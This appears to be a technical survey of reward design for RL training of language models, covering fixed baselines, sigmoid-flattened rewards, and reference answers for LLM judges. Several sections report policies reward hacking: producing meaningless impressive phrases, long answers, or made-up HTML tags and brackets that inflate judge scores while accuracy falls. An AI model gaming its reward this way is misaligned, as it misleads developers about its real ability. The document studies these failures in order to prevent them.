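Under simplifying assumptions, Huang and colleagues prove that fixed weights are a good choice only when all criteria have the same room for improvement, and that the loss from fixing them grows as that room becomes more uneven. In experiments with three models, their method, which adapts the weights, raised the average over six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.5 points compared with the best fixed weighting. Both the fixed and the adaptive weights fed into pairwise comparisons, so the result supports keeping absolute scores alongside comparisons.

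A different objection is that a common mediocre answer can receive more total weight than a better answer that appears only once, as Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*. Suppose a group contains one excellent response, four nearly identical mediocre ones and three failures, and a tie counts as half a win. The excellent response gets an advantage of 1.67. The mediocre responses get 0.48 each and 1.91 in total, so training reinforces the mediocre approach more than the excellent one.

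Pointwise scores can have the same problem, but unlike win rates, they can also show how far ahead the excellent response is. If the scores are 10 for the excellent response, 6 for each mediocre one and 2 for each failure, the excellent response gets 1.89 and the four mediocre ones get 1.51 in total.

Lin and colleagues keep the ranking but give the best response extra reward. It earns 1, other valid responses earn between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on their rank, and invalid responses earn −1. In the example, the excellent response would earn 1 and the mediocre ones 0.2 each, or 0.8 in total.

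The experiments used 12 programming contest problems with no known perfect solution, and scored each solution by running it, without a language-model judge. Qwen3-8B's contest rating rose from 845 to 903 with raw scores, to 960 with evenly spaced rank rewards and to 987 with extra credit for the winner. On USACO, a benchmark of olympiad problems with exact solutions, accuracy was 39.7% with evenly spaced rewards and 43.3% with extra credit. The top-ranked program in these experiments always had the best score. With a language-model judge, the extra credit would go to whichever response the judge ranked first, even if that response had won by exploiting a bias.

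## The case for comparing with a fixed baseline response

A win rate against siblings can't show whether the policy is improving. A developer can avoid this by storing one baseline response for each prompt before training and comparing every new response with it. The reward is the probability that the new response wins.

If the judge answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether the new response is better, the developer can use the probability it gave to "yes". After written reasoning, this probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so the reward is in effect 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A developer with a pointwise reward model can score both responses and put the difference through the sigmoid $\sigma$, the S-shaped function in the Bradley–Terry model:

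$$r=\sigma(s-s_{\text{base}}).$$

Scoring a response against a stored baseline takes about as much computation as scoring it against a random pivot: one comparison, or two if the judge reads the pair in both orders. But the pivot changes with every group, so a winning response may be good in one group and poor in another. A stored baseline keeps the standard for each prompt fixed. If the policy's win rate against its baselines rises from 50% to 80% over a week, the policy has improved, at least according to the judge.

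### Why an opponent that stands still stops teaching

Suppose the judge returns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the policy's responses to a prompt win with probability $p$. The expected reward is then $p$, which can't exceed 1. The log-odds of winning, $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, have no such limit and keep rising as the policy pulls ahead. Since $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$,

$$\frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p).$$

This slope is the reward the policy gains per unit of log-odds, so it measures how strongly training pulls on the log-odds. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a mixture of wins and losses, so the pull becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when groups are very large. The pull is weaker in small groups, because sometimes every response wins and the group provides no training signal.

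| Win probability | No division | GRPO, very large group | GRPO, group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.026 |

At a win probability of 0.99, the pull without the division is 4% of its value at an even match. With the division, it is 20% in a very large group but only about 6% in a group of eight.

The formula is symmetrical, so a baseline that the policy beats 1% of the time provides as little training signal as one it beats 99% of the time. The 1% case is worse for the developer because the policy is stuck while it is still worse than the baseline and has the most to learn.

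If the judge returns probabilities instead of wins and losses, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel the flattening almost completely. Suppose four responses are ahead of the baseline by 4.4, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 in log-odds. Their win probabilities all lie between 0.987 and 0.992, but their advantages are −1.38, −0.40, 0.49 and 1.30, close to those of any four evenly spaced scores. The sigmoid shrinks every gap in the group by about the same factor, and the division scales the gaps back up.

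### Pairwise-RL

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, trained language models at ByteDance against stored baselines and called the method Pairwise-RL. For each prompt, the starting policy wrote several responses, and the one that a pointwise reward model scored highest became the baseline. They call this baseline the "ground truth", though it isn't a known correct answer.

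The judge was trained on about 262,000 human-labelled pairs to predict whether one response is better than another, without writing any reasoning. For each new response, it answers two yes-or-no questions: is the response better than the baseline, and is the baseline better than the response? The reward is the average of the probability of "yes" to the first question and the probability of "no" to the second. If the response and the baseline are identical, the reward is exactly 0.5, even if the judge is biased toward "yes" or toward one position.

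Xu and colleagues used PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward. Because the reward depends on the baseline response, that network needs the baseline as an input. When they left it out, the trained policy scored lower in five of six categories. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no second network predicting the reward.

Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on the company's internal tests with a 70-billion-parameter policy, compared with 50.9 for standard PPO. On public benchmarks, it gained 3.0 points on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and lost 1.5 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

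Xu and colleagues credit part of the improvement to the way the reward flattens. Once a response is far ahead of its baseline, further gains add almost nothing to the reward, so training should concentrate on prompts where the two are closely matched. They argue that this keeps the policy from over-optimizing prompts where it already beats the baseline, and so reduces reward hacking.

The results can't confirm this, because Pairwise-RL also used a better judge. In a test with smaller models, the pairwise judge agreed with the human labels on 69.5% of in-house pairs and the pointwise one on 65.8%. Xu and colleagues didn't report a run with the same judge and an unflattened reward.

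### Testing the safeguard

Earlier work on scalar reward models comes closer to such a test. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used the logarithm of the win probability, $\ln\sigma(s-s_{\text{base}})$, as the reward. Its slope is $1-p$, which is 0.99 when the policy wins 1% of the time and 0.01 when it wins 99% of the time. The pull therefore stays strong below the baseline and fades only above it, which makes a baseline that is too strong much less of a problem. (The method needs probabilities, because the logarithm of a plain 0 is minus infinity.)

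Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses, one that beats the baseline 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01. They argue that if the baseline is already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses, and that a learned reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably.

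They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO to be helpful or harmless, and varied the KL penalty to obtain policies that had drifted by different amounts from the starting policy. At every distance, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one. This held under two evaluators not used in training, a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2. Unlike the prompted model, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the reward model used for PPO, so it may share some of its faults.

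This result suggests that flattening does more than slow training down, since a policy that only moved more slowly along the same path would do no better than the other at the same distance. The policies trained on the transformed reward also relied less on two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. That may not explain the whole gain, because these policies also wrote fewer very poor responses.

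In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the plain sigmoid, which Pairwise-RL would also apply to pointwise scores, using responses from the starting policy as baselines. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data, then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the starting policy's, adjusting for length.

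| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log of the win probability | 47.6% |
| Raw score from a reward model averaged from five | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled linearly to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Win probability | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score ruined the policy, which learned to produce long answers and strings of impressive but meaningless phrases. The sigmoid prevented this, but linear rescaling came within four points of the sigmoid's result without using a baseline, so most of the benefit in the first pass through the data may have come from keeping the rewards small and bounded. With the KL coefficient held constant, smaller rewards also make the penalty for drift larger relative to the reward, and raising the coefficient tenfold improved the win rate of a policy trained on raw scores. The sigmoid showed a clearer advantage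 in a second pass, when the policy trained on linearly rescaled scores declined and the one trained on win probabilities did not.

The logarithm did much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that it has no lower limit, so a very poor response can produce an extremely negative reward.

Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's win probabilities with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two rose together until the win probability reached about 0.8, above which the reward model predicted the verdicts poorly. This supports the argument that late gains are often spurious, but the sigmoid is still fairly steep at 0.8, where its slope is 0.16, or 64% of its maximum. A policy that gets from 0.8 to 0.95 by exploiting the judge still gains an extra 0.15 in reward.

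The protection was much weaker with GRPO. Fu and colleagues trained four models on another set of conversations and used GPT-5-nano to compare the trained models with their starting policies.

| Policy and algorithm | Raw score | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, PPO | Fell to zero | Stable |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PPO | Collapsed | Stayed above 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO | 0.84 | 0.81 |

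In the GRPO run on Llama with raw scores, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the reward kept rising. The same thing happened, less severely, in the run with win probabilities. For the two Gemma2 models under GRPO, the choice of reward made little difference.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the sigmoid mainly helps PPO's second network, which struggles to predict very large rewards. GRPO probably also benefits less because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores most of the differences that the sigmoid compressed. The sigmoid still gives some protection against outliers. If four responses are ahead of the baseline by 0, 0.5, 1 and 6 in log-odds, it lowers the last one's advantage from 1.71 to 1.55.

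Even with PPO, the sigmoid did little to raise the peak win rate, but it kept the policy near that peak for longer, which gave the developer more time to stop. In these runs, the reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, and Fu and colleagues recommend stopping training at that plateau.

### What a flat reward hides

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) regard the same flattening as a defect. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, they study how many comparisons a policy needs to learn which responses are best. If a new response is compared with one from a weak policy, it almost always wins, even when it is far from the best possible response, so the policy learns little from the verdict about how to improve.

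The difficulty arises because converting an error in the estimated win probability into an error in estimated quality requires dividing by the slope, $p(1-p)$. An error of one percentage point becomes 0.04 units of log-odds at an even match, but about one unit at a win probability of 0.99. The slope shrinks exponentially as the quality gap widens, so earlier guarantees for methods of this kind required a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with the range of the rewards.

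It takes hundreds of comparisons with the baseline to tell apart the two responses that beat it 99% and 99.9% of the time, because the first loses only about once in 100 comparisons and the second about once in 1,000. If the judge compares the two responses directly, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the second will win 91% of the time, so a handful of verdicts would be enough. Wang and colleagues consider the gap mostly negligible, but by Chen and colleagues' reasoning it is useful information that a weak baseline hides.

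Which view is right depends on what differences remain between the responses. If the baseline for a mathematics prompt is a proof that goes wrong in its first line, a proof with one small gap and a complete proof would both beat it almost every time. A reward that treats them alike would not teach the policy to close the gap, which is what it should learn next. A flat reward is better when the prompt asks for a friendly email and every response is already polite and clear, because the judge may otherwise separate them by length or by the number of compliments.

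A developer can test the baseline by asking people or a better judge to compare responses that the training judge gave a win probability of 0.9 with others that it gave 0.99. If the 0.99 responses win clearly more often, the baseline is too weak for the policy. If they win about half the time, the training judge can no longer tell better responses from worse ones at this level, and a stronger baseline would only push the policy toward the judge's mistakes again. By this standard, the reward models that Fu and colleagues used gave little useful signal above a win probability of 0.8. They were small and ranked only about 70% of held-out pairs correctly. A more accurate judge might remain useful for longer.

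Even where saturation is desirable, it works only together with a penalty on drift. A policy that already wins 99% of its comparisons can gain at most another 0.01 in reward. If the KL penalty has coefficient $\beta$, further drift of more than $0.01/\beta$ adds more penalty than the policy can gain in reward. That limit is 2 units with the coefficient of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used in their first experiments, and 10 units with the 0.001 that Xu and colleagues used. This limit holds only if nothing rescales the reward separately from the penalty, as GRPO does when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

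Saturation also does not help early in training, when the incentive to raise the judge's score is strongest. If the judge favours long responses, the policy can learn to write them while it and the baseline are still about equally likely to win.

### Choosing the baseline and replacing it

Xu and colleagues varied the strength of the baseline in runs with a smaller policy. For each prompt, they stored one sample from the starting policy, the best of several samples, or the worst of five.

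| Baseline | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Single sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

The best of 30 responses worked best as the baseline, although it should have been very hard to beat. If the reward model and the judge had ranked responses in the same order, a new sample from the starting policy would have beaten it only 1 time in 31. The two models disagree often enough that the real odds are better, and the policy improves during training, so a baseline that looks too strong at first may be about right later.

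Xu and colleagues attribute the decline beyond 30 samples to the reward model that selected the baselines, because the more responses it scores, the more likely the highest score is a mistake. They think a single sample did poorly because its quality is uneven, so the same win probability represents different levels of work on different prompts. Both explanations are plausible, but the results span only 2.5 points and their order varies by category, with the single sample doing best in coding.

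Wang and colleagues recommend a baseline that is good but within the policy's reach, and in a range where the reward model is still reliable. By default, they used the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores, which is roughly the level of the best of five or six samples.

Using several baselines of different strengths can keep the reward informative for longer. Suppose a developer stores three baselines, with quality 0, 2 and 4 in log-odds, and rewards a response with its average probability of beating them. When the policy reaches level 4, the slope of this reward with respect to quality is 0.124, about seven times what the weakest baseline alone would give. However, this method needs three times as many comparisons, and the initial slope is about half as large because the policy seldom beats the two stronger baselines at the start.

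Fu and colleagues found that ten baselines did no better than one, but all ten came from the same starting policy and so were of similar strength. Their result shows that averaging over more baselines of the same kind adds little, but not whether baselines of differing strength would help. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, also compare each response with several stored ones, but count its wins instead of averaging probabilities.

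A developer can also update the baseline using the current policy. Chen and colleagues keep the opponent fixed for an interval of training, then replace it with the policy trained during that interval. They prove that, with this schedule and a bonus for exploring responses likely to beat the opponent, the number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially with the range of the rewards. Their method trains the policy directly on the pairs, without GRPO, so the guarantee doesn't apply to GRPO, but the reason for updating the opponent still does. *RRC* describes a common recipe in which the opponent is the response that the current policy produces by always choosing the most likely next token, so the baseline changes with every policy update.

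Renewing the baseline keeps the comparison close to even, but it loses the two properties that made a fixed baseline attractive. The average win rate falls back toward one half at every renewal, so it no longer shows overall progress. The reward also never stays flat for long, so a flaw in the judge can compound. If a judge prefers longer responses and the baseline has 200 words, the policy may learn to win with 250. After the renewal, the baseline has 250 words, and the policy may learn to write 300 to win again.

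Renewing the baselines only when the policy reaches a set win rate against them, such as 80%, limits these losses, particularly if the developer keeps the original baselines for monitoring. A win rate of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so after three such rounds the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the policy will beat the original baselines 98.5% of the time, which is odds of 64 to 1. If the judge compares the policy with those baselines directly and prefers it much less often than that, the rounds haven't added up to steady improvement on a single scale.

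Responses from a stronger model raise the standard without tying it to the policy's progress. But if the policy wins only 5% of the time at first, all eight responses lose in about two-thirds of groups. The stronger model's responses may also differ from the policy's in format and tone, and the policy might gain more by copying these than by improving the content. Xu and colleagues sampled their baselines from the starting policy partly because they expect a judge to compare responses more reliably when they come from similar sources. A developer who wants the higher standard can begin with the policy's own best samples and introduce the stronger model's responses once the policy wins a reasonable share of comparisons against them.

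## The case for grading against a known correct answer

A response can beat a strong baseline and still be wrong. If the developer knows the right answer, the judge can check each response against it. For example, a response might give 1 as the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. A judge without the right answer has to do the arithmetic itself or guess from how convincing the working looks. If its prompt includes the right answer, 4, it only has to compare the two numbers.

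The verdict is usually a plain right or wrong, and it doesn't depend on the other responses in the group. If the judge matches answers properly, the average reward is the policy's accuracy, so the developer can track progress during training. Ties are also easy to interpret. When all eight responses to a prompt match the reference answer, the policy has nothing left to learn about correctness from that prompt.

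### Judging with and without the answer

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps a judge. They took reasoning questions from 41 sources, collected responses from 22 models and had at least two people check each response they kept. The test has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, so guessing would score 50%. The answers are numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice selections and short pieces of text, in equal shares. The table gives the accuracy of some of the judges they tested.

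| Judge | With the answer | Without the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |

Seeing the correct answer cut Qwen3-32B's error rate as a judge from 21.1% to 4.2%. With the answer, the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did slightly better than Qwen3-235B did without it. The smallest Llama judge did not improve and stayed below chance, so a judge needs some competence even to compare a response with a known answer.

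Matching is easy when the answer is a whole number and harder when people can write the same answer in many ways. The rule-based checker that Aggarwal and colleagues tested failed to match $-4ni$ with $-4in$ when the imaginary unit was in a different typeface in one of them. It also rejected an infinite product because the index was $m$ in the response and $n$ in the reference answer.

Language-model judges handle notation better, but Yan and colleagues found similar mistakes. GPT-4o judged 96.9% of responses correctly when the answer was an integer, 87.1% when it consisted of several values and 78.1% when it was an equation. Judges often rejected correct values listed in a different order, or unsimplified expressions that equalled the reference answer. For text answers that could be phrased in different ways, GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.3%.

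Partial answers raise a different problem. If an equation has the roots 2 and −3 and a response gives only 2, marking it wrong treats it like a response that gives neither root. Partial credit would need a rule for how much credit to give for one root. Aggarwal and colleagues left multi-part questions out of their benchmark, partly to avoid such decisions.

The judge also has to find the final answer in a long explanation. A response may consider the answer 1, reject it, settle on 4 and then mention 1 again. Developers therefore often require the policy to put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box.

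To find the hardest cases, Yan and colleagues had five strong judges grade about 1.45 million responses and looked for those on which the judges split three to two. In the resulting 1,000-response test, people had marked 709 responses as wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B scored barely higher, at 72.6% and 71.8%. Qwen3-32B was one of the five judges used to select the responses, which partly explains its low score, but GPT-4o was not. The best general-purpose judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 87.9%. Such responses are rare in an ordinary sample, but training can lead a policy to produce them often if the judge accepts them.

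### When the judge has to supply its own answer

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested what happens when a policy trains against a judge that is right four times in five without seeing the correct answer. The experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Qwen3-4B served as both policy and judge. It wrote four responses to each training question and accepted or rejected each one. Zhou then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, to make accepted responses more likely than rejected ones.

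A program checked the policy's final answers to the test questions against an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw. Zhou also made the policy answer in a short fixed format that left little room for reasoning, so that it would often be wrong.

After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the responses to the test questions, up from 71.6%, while the share of correct responses stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key instead, without changing the rest of the training, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by three percentage points. The gap had therefore widened because of the judge's verdicts, not because of DPO.

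Other judges that were not given the correct answer did little better. Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of the trained policy's wrong answers. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that had to be unanimous still accepted 55%.

How far such a judge can overstate the policy's accuracy depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

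$$(1-a)f-a(1-t)\;\le\;1-a.$$

At 20% accuracy, the overstatement can reach 80 percentage points, and in Zhou's experiment it reached 74. When the policy could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy, the overstatement after training was only 9 points.

Zhou then changed the judge's instructions and tested it on responses to 128 questions. When told to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject the response when unsure, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. In another version, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, and a response passed only if its answer matched. This judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, although it could still see the response. The test had only about 90 wrong answers, so that is roughly one acceptance. But a version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the response gave nearly the same rate on the full test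 set, which had over a thousand wrong answers.

The written answer is a substitute for a reference answer. Once the judge has committed to it, grading consists of matching two answers, and the judge can accept a wrong response only if it makes the same mistake itself. If the judge solves a share $s$ of the problems that the policy gets wrong, then

$$f\le 1-s.$$

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so it could accept a wrong answer on at most 7% of them. The measured rate was lower because a wrong response rarely matches the judge's own wrong answer. With a true reference answer and perfect matching, no wrong answer is accepted. A judge that only assesses how plausible a response looks has no comparable limit on the wrong answers it accepts.

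Zhou attributes the high rate under the earlier instructions to anchoring, meaning that seeing a response biases the judge's own solution toward it. Some of the improvement may instead come from more reasoning. The ordinary judge was limited to 256 output tokens and gave its score before its explanation, so it may have scored the response without solving the problem. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved the problems itself could reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

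The experiment also suited this method because the policy had little room to reason and the judge had more, so the two were unlikely to make the same mistakes. Zhou notes that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection. The method also doesn't help when the judge can't solve the problems. In a programming experiment, Zhou had a judge choose among 16 programs and measured how far its acceptance rate exceeded the share that passed the tests. Committing to a solution first reduced this gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8B judge but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

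When the judge's independent solutions supplied the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This set-up prevented the reward from rising without a real improvement in accuracy, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

### How good the matching has to be

Aggarwal and colleagues tested how the quality of answer matching affects training. They built the Principia Collection, about 249,000 graduate-level problems in mathematics and physics whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the problems and solved each one eight times. If at least five of the eight answers were equivalent, that answer became the reference. Some reference answers may be wrong, since even a strong model can make the same mistake in most of its attempts.

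They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on this collection and, in separate runs, on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems with mostly short answers. Each run used one of three verifiers to decide whether a response matched the reference answer. These were math-verify, the rule-based checker; general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for this task; and GPT-OSS-120B itself. The policy scores are averages over benchmarks with several kinds of answers.

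| Verifier | Agreement with people on disputed answers | Policy trained on short answers | Policy trained on complex answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 13.31 | 13.31 |
| math-verify | 5.95% | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier | 82.74% | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of verifier made a difference of less than two points when answers were short, but it determined whether training worked when they were complex. There, training with the small verifier left the policy worse than before, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 12.5% to 0.4%.

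The agreement figures come from 168 answers, chosen to be difficult, on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, so they are not ordinary accuracy rates. This selection made math-verify look especially bad, because it had to be wrong whenever o3 was right. That helps explain why a rule with 6% agreement could train a better policy than a verifier with 83%.

It probably also matters whether a verifier's errors are accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones. On the disputed answers, general-verifier accepted about 93% of the correct ones and, judging from its other published figures, about 15% of the wrong ones. If these rates held in training and one response in ten was correct, the verifier would accept about 9 correct responses and 13 or 14 wrong ones out of every 100, so most rewards would go to wrong answers.

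Even so, a correct response would have a 93% chance of a reward and a wrong one only 15%. If the mistakes were random, training would still favour correct responses. Training goes wrong if the policy finds a type of wrong answer that the verifier nearly always accepts. A checker that rejects correct answers in unusual notation can slow the policy's learning or push it toward standard notation, but those rejections don't reward wrong answers. Rule-based checkers do also accept some wrong answers. This explanation of the failed run is a guess, because Aggarwal and colleagues report the run's scores but not what the policy wrote.

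Their conclusion that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training is too general to draw from this run, which had no KL penalty. In another experiment, they used the same general-verifier with a small KL penalty to train Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 problems with answers that rules can't check. Its average score over five mathematics competitions rose from 35.20 to 37.67. The two experiments also used different policies and problems, so the penalty may not be what prevented the damage.

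GPT-OSS-120B may also have had an advantage as a verifier, since it compared responses with answers it had written itself. But that can't explain much of its small lead on short answers, where the references came from elsewhere.

### When the reference made no difference

The experiment with Qwen3-1.7B also produced the best evidence against the need for a reference answer. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the policy with language-model judges that either had the answer in their prompts or didn't. Including the answer raised Qwen3-32B's judging accuracy by 16 percentage points. They then trained one version of this judge with the answer and another without it. The version with the answer reached 92% accuracy, still about ten points ahead of the other. Yet the policies' average competition scores differed little whether or not the judges had the answer.

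| Judge | Policy trained without the answer | Policy trained with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.84 | 40.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.88 | 41.16 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.41 | 43.24 |

One possible reason is that the judge without the answer had learned from it indirectly. Both trained judges learned from GPT-OSS-120B's correct-or-incorrect labels on 16 responses per problem from this same policy, so they could learn what the policy's typical mistakes look like. This can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained 32B judge also did as well without the answer as with it.

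The difference in size is a better explanation. A 32B judge can solve many problems that a 1.7B policy is still learning to solve, so it can often work out the answer itself, as Zhou's judge did. The 1.7B judge was no better at mathematics than the policy, and giving it the reference answer added 1.9 points. A developer training its strongest model doesn't have a much larger judge to use, so the 1.7B judge's result may be more relevant.

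GRPO can also tolerate a fair number of random mistakes. If a judge gives 1 to responses it accepts and 0 to the rest, the average reward of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by $t-f$. On a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, a judge with accuracy $A$ has

$$t-f=2A-1.$$

A judge with 92% accuracy gives a difference of 0.84, while one with 82% accuracy gives 0.64. The less accurate judge provides about a quarter less signal but still pushes training in the same direction. Training can still go wrong if the policy can find the judge's mistakes and repeat them, as happened in Zhou's experiment, where the judge was no larger than the policy and four in five responses were wrong.

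The judge without the answer may even have checked the reasoning more closely. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that a language-model judge, unlike a rule, can find errors in the reasoning as well as in the final answer. A judge given the correct answer may just compare it with the final answer, and so accept a lucky guess that a judge who had to check the reasoning might reject. The researchers did not test whether this happened.

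The scores are also too noisy to rule out a small benefit from the reference answer. On individual competitions, the policies trained with the two trained 32B judges differed by up to 3.5 points, and neither was consistently ahead. On physics problems, which neither policy had trained on, the reference answer was associated with a gain of 0.6 points with the trained 32B judge and 1.8 with the untrained one.

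In these results, a reference answer is less valuable when the judge is much stronger than the policy, but the training runs lasted at most 1,000 steps. A longer run would give the policy more time to find errors that the judge makes only when it lacks the reference answer.

### Exploiting a judge that can see the answer

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues showed that a policy can also exploit a judge that has the correct answer. They trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saw the problem, the correct answer and the whole response, including the reasoning, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of test problems each policy solved after training.

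| Reward used in training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule-based check of the answer | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Judge with the answer | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge with the answer, plus a KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge with the answer, plus gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The larger policy almost completely lost its ability to give correct answers. In the runs without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early. Ackermann and colleagues saw the policy add excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge scored highly.

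The judge failed because its prompt included the response, so the policy could learn to write text that swayed the judge. The matching itself was easy, since GSM8K answers are numbers that a simple rule can compare. Other researchers have fooled much stronger judges with nearly empty responses. A reference answer helps only if the judge keeps comparing the response with it.

Gradient regularization limited the damage better than a KL penalty. It penalizes large gradients, which steers training away from narrow peaks where a small change in the policy causes a large change in reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often occur at such peaks, though they acknowledge that a judge could also be wrong over a broad, flat region. Even with gradient regularization, both policies solved fewer problems than those trained with the simple rule.

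A judge with 1.5 billion parameters is weak, and better judges that are given the correct answer can train good policies. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with several verifiers. The policy improved substantially with gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-4B as the judge, while judges that had done poorly on the team's benchmark could make the policy worse.

A developer can also show the judge only the final answer, which leaves the policy much less text to exploit. This isn't enough by itself, because general-verifier compares only final answers and the policy trained with it on Principia still deteriorated. If a rule can compare answers reliably, as on GSM8K, the developer has little reason to use a judge for correctness.

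### What a correct answer can't check

A reference answer removes the errors that a judge makes because it lacks the solution. If the judge compares the two answers, a response that gives 1 when the reference is 4 will fail, however confident its tone or plausible its working. The judge can still misread the response, fail to recognise an equivalent form of the answer or be distracted from the comparison by other text, though a stronger judge makes these errors less often.

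The reference answer can also be wrong. Suppose 5% of the answers in a training set are wrong and the policy learns to solve every problem. A perfect matcher would then give it an average reward of 0.95, and the policy could raise that only by reproducing the mistakes. Wrong reference answers are a particular risk when a model wrote them, as with Principia, because the policy may eventually solve problems that the other model could not.

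A correct answer is weak evidence of how the policy reached it. A complete derivation and a lucky guess both earn a 1 if they end in the correct answer. A developer who wants good reasoning or good writing has to ask the judge to grade those separately. An essay has no single correct answer, so the most a developer can put in the judge's prompt is an example of good work.

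## Using an example answer as the standard for open-ended tasks

A request for advice, a letter or a story has many good answers, so a response can differ from the reference answer and still be right. The reference mainly shows the judge how good a response should be, and in what style, length and level of detail. It may also contain facts, but it can't show that a response with different facts is wrong. The judge either scores one response against the reference or decides which of two responses to the same prompt is closer to it in quality.

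### A safe answer that loses to a dangerous one

Suppose a user asks how to thaw a small frozen chicken. The reference answer is "Thaw the chicken on a plate in the fridge for a day, then cook it within two days." The policy writes two responses:

- "Seal it in a bag and submerge it in cold water, changing the water every half hour, and cook it immediately."
- "Thaw the chicken on a plate on the counter for a day, then cook it within two days."

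The first method is safe, while the second could cause food poisoning. But 16 of the second response's 18 words match the reference, compared with 5 of the first response's 21. A judge that looks for the closest match would probably choose the second. With a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, GRPO would give the dangerous response an advantage of 1 and the safe one −1.

A better prompt solves part of this problem. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt called RefEval that asks the judge which of two responses follows the user's instruction better. It describes the reference as factually correct and tells the judge to check the responses' facts against it, which should expose the advice to use the counter. But it also tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which counts against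 the cold-water method.

### What the example adds to a judge's accuracy

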